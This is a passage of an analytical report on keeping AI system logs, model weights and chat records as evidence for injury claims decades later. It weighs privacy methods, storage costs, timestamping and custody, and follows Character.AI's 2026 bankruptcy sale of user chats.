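The Washington Post found 12 public court cases in two years that cited AI chats, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The real number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Both numbers are small compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Police often don't need the company's help because they find the chats on a suspect's phone.

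In one of the cases, a teenager sued four social media companies over his mental health, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. It included a question about his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. Still, an injured person who asks a court for a company's logs should expect the company to request that person's logs too.

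### Ways to keep evidence and protect people

Engineers have several ways to reduce the conflict. The table applies six of them to the triage system.

| Method | Attribution it preserves | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms, with the key stored separately | Replay, exposure records and warnings to patients | Very little | The details identify the patient anyway, or someone steals or loses the key |
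| Provider keeps hashes, user keeps the content | Proof that a record is genuine | The provider's ability to search for patterns | The user loses the content, or an outsider guesses it |
| Encryption with divided keys | Everything, once enough key holders agree | Quick access | Holders disappear, or conspire |
| Deletion by destroying a key | Everything until then | Everything about that person afterwards | Someone has kept a copy of the key or the data |
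| Random sample of full logs | Error rates and common faults | Most individual patients' evidence | The sample is not really random |
| Long retention for high-stakes decisions only | Full evidence for those decisions | Harm from everyday uses | Nobody foresaw which uses were high-stakes |

Pseudonyms are the easiest of these to apply, but they protect less than people expect. Suppose the emergency department sees 200 patients a day, about 100 of them women. With ages spread over some 90 years, on average about one of those women will be 58. Anyone who knows that a 58-year-old neighbour went there on 1 June has a good chance of finding her entry without the key. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth could single out 87 percent of Americans, though a later estimate by Philippe Golle was 63 percent. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research on attacks that undo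 pseudonyms and similar protections. Because the hospital can match the codes to names, its records are still personal data under the GDPR.

Hashes need care for a similar reason. If an entry contains only a whole-number age up to 110, a creatinine value between 40 and 1,000 and one of five rankings, there are about 530,000 possible entries. A computer can hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the patient keeps that number with her copy. But she has no reason to think a file from 2029 is important enough to keep. The hospital is more likely to keep the number, though it may also be a defendant.

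Dividing a key means giving several parties a share of it, so that none of them can open the archive alone. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require three holders, the engineer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

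Suppose the hospital, the provider, a regulator, a court and a patients' association each hold a share of the archive's key, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of losing it by 2040. If any three shares can open the archive, there is an 84 percent chance that it can still be opened then. The chance is 70 percent with one key and one holder, and 17 percent if all five shares are required. Requiring only two shares would raise the chance to 97 percent, but the hospital and the provider could then read everything without the other holders.

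The write-once storage that brokers use leaves no way to erase one person's data early. Deleting an encryption key solves this problem. If a hospital encrypts each patient's entries under a separate key, it can delete that key to make every copy unreadable, including backups. The entries stay unreadable only as long as the encryption holds, and it may weaken over the decades. Deleting the key also prevents investigators from using the entries to trace a harm, just as deleting the file would.

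A random sample of logs can reveal a common error but leaves out most individual patients. If the hospitals keep 5 percent of full logs, they will have about 250 of the 5,000 kidney patients' visits, enough to notice that a bad entry appears often. But they can expect to have logs for only two of the 40 patients with kidney failure, with a 13 percent chance of having none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The hospitals must also choose the sample before anyone can delete logs from it, or they will have the problem that Wang saw in OpenAI's logs.

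The last method fits triage well because the AI Act already lists triage as high-risk. But the method would not cover a woman who asked a general chatbot about her swollen ankles in 2029, got a reassuring answer and stayed at home.

### The case for deleting early

Each extra year of storage increases the chance that the logs will be stolen. If the yearly risk of a breach is 1 percent, the risk over 25 years is about 22 percent (1 − 0.99²⁵). Leaked medical secrets can still hurt people after that long. The logs may also reach police, opponents in a lawsuit or the buyer of a bankrupt firm, as the chatbot company Character.AI plans for its adult users' data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that companies that cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin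 with".

In a hospital, the strongest objection to keeping logs may be that patients will withhold information. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, called the May 2025 order "very worrying" because it covered supposedly temporary chats and the data of paying customers. A patient who knows that her words will stay on file until 2059 may not tell the nurse that she drinks, much as pilots' unions feared that longer recordings would make crews guarded. The triage system would then rank her on incomplete information, so keeping the log could cause the kind of harm it is meant to trace.

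Supporters of long retention can answer part of this objection. OpenAI said it kept the logs covered by the 2025 order in a separate system that only a small, audited team could open, and only to meet legal duties. A legislature could go further and bar police from using an archive meant for injured patients. But a later legislature could lift the ban, and OpenAI's arrangement has so far had to last only months rather than decades.

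### The case for keeping records longer

An injured person without records usually has no claim, even if she had no say in their deletion. Early deletion also favours the company, whose staff may remember its test results and complaints when she has no evidence. Even a deletion she asked for can work against her. If she told the hospital in 2031 to erase her triage log to protect her privacy, she also gave up evidence of an injury she did not yet know about. The hospital could at least offer her a copy before erasing the log.

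Her request can also affect the evidence other patients rely on. If healthy people erase their records more often than sick people do, or the reverse, the comparison between exposed and unexposed patients becomes distorted.

The objection that thousands of people would carry a privacy risk for the sake of a few is much stronger against full logs than against exposure records. In the triage example, 5,000 patients' records would stay on file so that 40 could use theirs. Researchers need data on all 5,000 patients to show that release 4.2 did harm, but for most of them a short exposure record and the later diagnosis are enough. The nurse's note about drinking matters mainly for replaying one woman's visit, and in 2029 nobody can tell whose visit that will be.

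## Cost, storage and custody over decades

An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day handles 73,000 visits a year. If the full log of each visit takes 100 kilobytes, three years of logs come to about 22 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Storing them until 2053 costs very little. Most of the money goes to protecting the logs, checking that they can still be read, and paying someone to look after them if the hospital or the provider closes.

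### What storage costs

The table assumes three copies of everything and an archive price of 12 euros per terabyte per year, roughly what the cheapest cloud tiers cost in 2025. The model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. The service using it gives a billion responses a day, each with 5 kilobytes of text.

| Record | Size | Three copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | €72 |
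| Training text of 4.6 trillion tokens, at four bytes each | 18 TB | €660 |
| 1,000 checkpoints saved during training | 2,000 TB | €72,000 |
| One year of responses, text only | 1,825 TB | €66,000 |
| The 20 likeliest tokens at each position in those responses | 21,900 TB | €790,000 |
| The probability of every possible token at each position | 36.5 million TB | €1.3 billion |

Deleting an old model therefore saves a company about 72 euros a year in archive storage. Text costs more because it accumulates. A service that kept every response for 25 years would be paying about 1.6 million euros a year by the end, which is still little for a company of that size.

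The last row is large because it covers the model's whole vocabulary at every token. With 100,000 entries at two bytes each, that is 200 kilobytes per token, or 100 megabytes for a 500-token response, which is 20,000 times the size of the response's text.

Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with six bytes for each token's number and probability, takes 60 kilobytes for a 500-token response, 12 times as much as the text, and investigators lose the less likely alternatives. If the 20 tokens hold 98 percent of the probability, an estimate of how often two runs can pick the same token is off by at most two percentage points at each position. But about ten of the 500 tokens will come from outside the list, so the software should always record the token it picked as well. Some systems discard unlikely tokens before picking, and for them a short list may be complete.

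A provider with a working copy of the model can recompute the probabilities, so it needs to store only the batch sizes and the key used to generate the random choices.

The hospital can afford to keep even the largest of these records. If a ranking is a dozen tokens long, the full probabilities take 2.4 megabytes per visit, or 175 gigabytes a year. Storing three copies would cost about six euros a year.

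### The other costs

Cloud companies charge extra for reading archived data, and the coldest tiers can take a day or two to deliver it. At an assumed 100 euros per terabyte, retrieving one year of the large service's text would cost about 180,000 euros, nearly three times the yearly cost of storing it.

Reading the records costs even more. If a lawyer spends five minutes removing other people's details from each of the 5,000 kidney patients' logs, at 200 euros an hour, the bill would be about 83,000 euros. METR's analysis of OpenAI's agents cost about 300 dollars per transcript in computing credits, though many of the transcripts were extremely long.

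Replay needs suitable chips. Two terabytes of weights fill at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 32 of them at an assumed three euros per chip per hour costs about 100 euros an hour, which is affordable while such chips exist. By 2040, investigators may depend on repaired old machines or on software that emulates them.

Anyone tracing a harm years later will also need someone who knows how the system fitted together. The cheapest precaution is a yearly test in which an engineer restores the archived system, reruns 20 stored visits and compares the new scores with the originals. If the test fails in 2031, the people who built the system can probably still say which file is missing, but by 2040 they may have forgotten or be impossible to find.

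Mahale knows of no monitoring tool that records what investigators need to separate a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps, so a provider that wanted these records would have to build one.

### The burden on small firms

Costs like these are hardest on small providers because the costs hardly depend on the number of customers. If complete logging takes an engineer 60 days to build, at 800 euros a day, it costs 48,000 euros. A provider serving 400 hospitals would spend 120 euros per hospital, while one serving three would spend 16,000 euros per hospital.

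Ready-made tools and templates can reduce the work. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for users of its software for governing AI agents, sets a retention period for each kind of record, moves records to cheaper storage after a year and suspends deletion during a legal hold. A small firm would still need a lawyer to check it, because some of its citations are wrong. It identifies Colorado's AI law by the number of an older insurance law, and it cites Article 12 of the AI Act for the six-month minimum, although the minimum is in Articles 19 and 26.

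Its retention periods also suit audits better than harms found years later. Audit logs last three years, but snapshots of a session's state last only 90 days unless an investigation is under way. The snapshots from the visit of 1 June 2029, the most useful material for replaying it, would be gone by the end of August.

Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because their systems can injure patients as seriously as those of large firms. Small firms are also more likely to close, and records are most at risk when a firm closes. Public money for shared tools and storage would help small firms more than an exemption would, without leaving patients worse off. A firm may also recover part of the cost of keeping good records when it is sold. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that mergers, restructuring and investors' checks before a purchase already create demand for forensic examination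 of models.

### How a record stays credible for 25 years

A court that examines a 2029 log in 2041 will want to know that nobody has rewritten it. Microsoft's template calls for a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. But whoever holds the whole chain can change an entry and then recompute every later hash, so an outsider also has to hold some of the hashes so that such a change can be detected.

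The hospital can do this with one short hash a day. Its software combines the hashes of the day's visits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers all 200. It sends that hash to a timestamp authority, which signs it together with the date. To prove later that one visit was among the 200, the hospital needs the entry, the signed hash and eight other hashes, because eight rounds of pairing can cover up to 256 visits. For one of a billion responses, it would need 30 other hashes. The hospital can also delete one patient's entry and keep its hash without breaking the proof for everyone else.

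The signature will weaken as computers and attacks improve. Suppose experts expect the 2029 method to stay safe until about 2039. Before then, the hospital gets a new timestamp that uses a stronger method and covers both the old timestamp and the hash. If someone breaks the old method in 2041, the new timestamp still proves that the old one existed when nobody could forge it. If the hospital misses the renewal, a forger in 2042 could produce a "2029" timestamp indistinguishable from the real one, and the hospital would have no way to fix the problem by then.

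Replacing a weakening hash function takes more work, because someone has to reread every file and compute new hashes before the old function fails. That is trivial for 22 gigabytes, but a large service would have to pay the retrieval charge on its whole archive.

Separate copies protect against loss. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost each year and nobody replaces it, a single copy has a 22 percent chance of being lost within 25 years. The chance of losing all three of three independent copies in that time is about 1 percent. Three copies in one cloud account are not independent, because the provider could delete them all over one unpaid bill. More copies also give thieves more targets. At the yearly breach risk of 1 percent assumed earlier, using three sites instead of one raises the 25-year risk from 22 to 53 percent. The copies therefore need to be encrypted, and the keys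 need separate holders.

File formats go out of use as well. Converting a file changes its hash, so the archive should keep the original beside the new version and record who converted it and with what software. After converting model weights, the archivist should also rerun some stored visits, because changing the number format can change the rounding.

These notes form part of the chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and whether anyone altered it. Established standards for digital evidence cover custody, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that these standards do not describe weights, prompts or retrieved text in detail. They also find little work on transferring custody between organisations, as would happen if the hospital passed its logs to the provider for replay. At a minimum, both sides should sign a record of the transfer's date, the reason for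 it and the hash of each file.

None of these methods can detect an entry that was false when it was written. If a software error logged a threshold of 0.60 while the system was using 0.70, the timestamps would protect the wrong number from undetected changes until 2053. The methods also cannot prove that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged has no hash to check.

Comparing the log with an independent record can catch some of these problems. If the hospital's admissions system registered 200 patients and the triage log has 197 entries, three entries are missing. Rerunning a few visits each month would probably expose the wrong threshold, too. Both checks work best in 2029, when someone can still correct the log.

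Each deletion needs a record of what was deleted, when and by whom. Microsoft's template keeps these records for only one year. After that, an investigator could not tell a log that a hospital lawfully deleted from one it never made. The records take almost no space, so there is little reason to discard them before the last possible claim expires.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Keeping records carefully is of little use if whoever holds them runs out of money. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

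Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court their conditions for any sale. These included better age checks, limits on training models with users' chats, and a chance for all users to delete their data before the sale (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Letting users delete their data would protect privacy, but some might delete evidence of a harm they had not yet connected with the chatbot. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard contract the company offered bidders in November included none of the states' nine conditions.

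On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the initial bidder for the platform at $10 million. The signed contract required a court order that let the chats move without users' further consent, freed the buyer from liability for conversations before the sale, and imposed no duties the buyer had not accepted (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Character.AI's assurances in the contract about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed.

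*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. In an injury suit, such a score could help show that the company had recognised a danger, and when. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms of the sale or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

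The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy expert to advise the court and called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous", according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered the appointment.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash made up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Adults' chats are to move with the platform so that users can keep reading them, but the accounts and data of users under 18 are not. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled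 for 7 and 8 December 2026.

The announcement does not mention evidence for the injury suits, and it is unclear whether the court has made a separate order to preserve it. Excluding minors' data keeps it from the buyer, but could leave the records that matter most in the children's cases with a company that has sold its business. The states also think the company probably classed many children as adults, in which case some children's chats would go to the buyer. The pending suits should already have triggered a litigation hold, but a hold works only while someone pays for the storage and knows where the files are.

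If the final terms resemble the November contract, the buyer will hold the adults' records without being liable for what happened in those conversations. Once users lose interest in their old chats, the buyer will have little reason to keep them unless a court requires it. The same applies to the models, which are part of the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale of data and models until it can establish how the company built them. A pause would also give the court time to order that a copy of the models be preserved. Without that copy, nobody could replay the old conversations after the buyer updates the models.

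States have won concessions in such a case before. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, more than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to its sale, mostly over privacy. Many of them had settled or stopped opposing the sale by the end of the hearing, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reported that the winning bidders, 23andMe's co-founder and a nonprofit institute, agreed to pay $305 million and accepted new limits.

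A sale could likewise require the buyer to preserve evidence. But customers' DNA data attracted bidders, and there may be no buyer for the logs of an obsolete triage system. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth.

### Who could take over the records

| Arrangement | What it could do for the triage patients | Main weakness |
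|---|---|---|
| Escrow: an independent company holds a deposit and releases it on agreed conditions | Keep the weights and software ready for replay | The deposit may be incomplete, or the escrow company may fail |
| Public archive | Let anyone check hashes, dates and lists of versions | It cannot hold patients' records or secret weights |
| Compulsory insurance | Pay compensation after the provider has closed | It preserves no evidence by itself |
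| Transfer to a regulator | Keep records that no buyer wants | The regulator needs money and skilled staff, and its archive would attract thieves |

Escrow suits the replay package best, on two conditions. The escrow company should run the package when it arrives and compare the results with those of the live system, because otherwise a missing tokenizer could go unnoticed until someone needs the package years later. The AI provider should also pay in advance, because yearly payments would stop if it went bankrupt.

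Many liability insurance policies cover only claims made while the policy is running, so a provider that closed in 2035 would have no cover for a claim in 2041. A policy covering harm that occurred in 2029, no matter when the patient claims, would still pay, provided someone can find the policy. An insurer could also require good records before selling a policy. After the sale, however, it would face the same temptation as the provider, because missing evidence could reduce what it had to pay.

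A regulator is the most plausible holder of last resort, especially for exposure records, which are small and need no special hardware. Each EU country must already make an arrangement for a bankrupt provider's technical documents, and could extend that arrangement to the rest of the archive.

### A schedule for the triage system

The schedule below assumes one provider and one hospital, which uses the system from January 2028 to the end of 2030. Staff cost 800 euros a day. The replay package, including the fine-tuning data and every release's retrieval store, takes up three terabytes.

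| Record | Holder | Period | What extends it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server traces | Provider | 90 days | An override, a complaint or a death | Under €100 |
| Full execution record of every visit | Hospital, encrypted | Five years from the visit | An investigation or likely claim | Included in the next row |
| The same for patients with a chronic illness or abnormal test result, plus a random 5 percent of the rest | Hospital, with the key divided among several holders | Until January 2053 | A pending claim | €10,000 |
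| Exposure record and history of settings | Hospital, with a copy at a health authority | 30 years from the visit | A pending claim or study | €13,000 |
| Replay package for each release | Escrow company | Until January 2053 | A substantial modification, which restarts the expiry period, or a pending claim | €28,000 |
| Hashes, timestamps and notes of deletions | Public archive, hospital and escrow company | As long as any record above | Renewal before a method weakens | €500 |

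The total is about 51,000 euros, close to the 50,000 assumed earlier for a company deciding whether to delete its records. Storage accounts for about 5 percent. Most of the rest is half a day of work a year on each of the hospital's two long-term archives, and a yearly rehearsal of the replay package at 1,000 euros. If the escrow fund earned 2 percent a year after inflation, the provider could cover its 25 years with a single payment of about 21,600 euros at launch. These figures exclude the cost of building the logging software and of legal review if a claim comes.

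The 58-year-old with raised creatinine would still have her full log in 2040 because her blood test was abnormal. A patient whose tests looked normal in 2029 would probably have only an exposure record. The five-year limit is a decision about privacy, since the hospital could keep everyone's full logs for hardly any more money.

The escrow row is the hardest to implement if another company hosts the base model and refuses to deposit its weights. The provider could ask that company to preserve the exact version and run replays under supervision, or at least to supply the full probabilities behind each ranking. Investigators could use those probabilities to see how close the model came to choosing "urgent" in 2029, but not to test what it would have chosen without the suspect entry.
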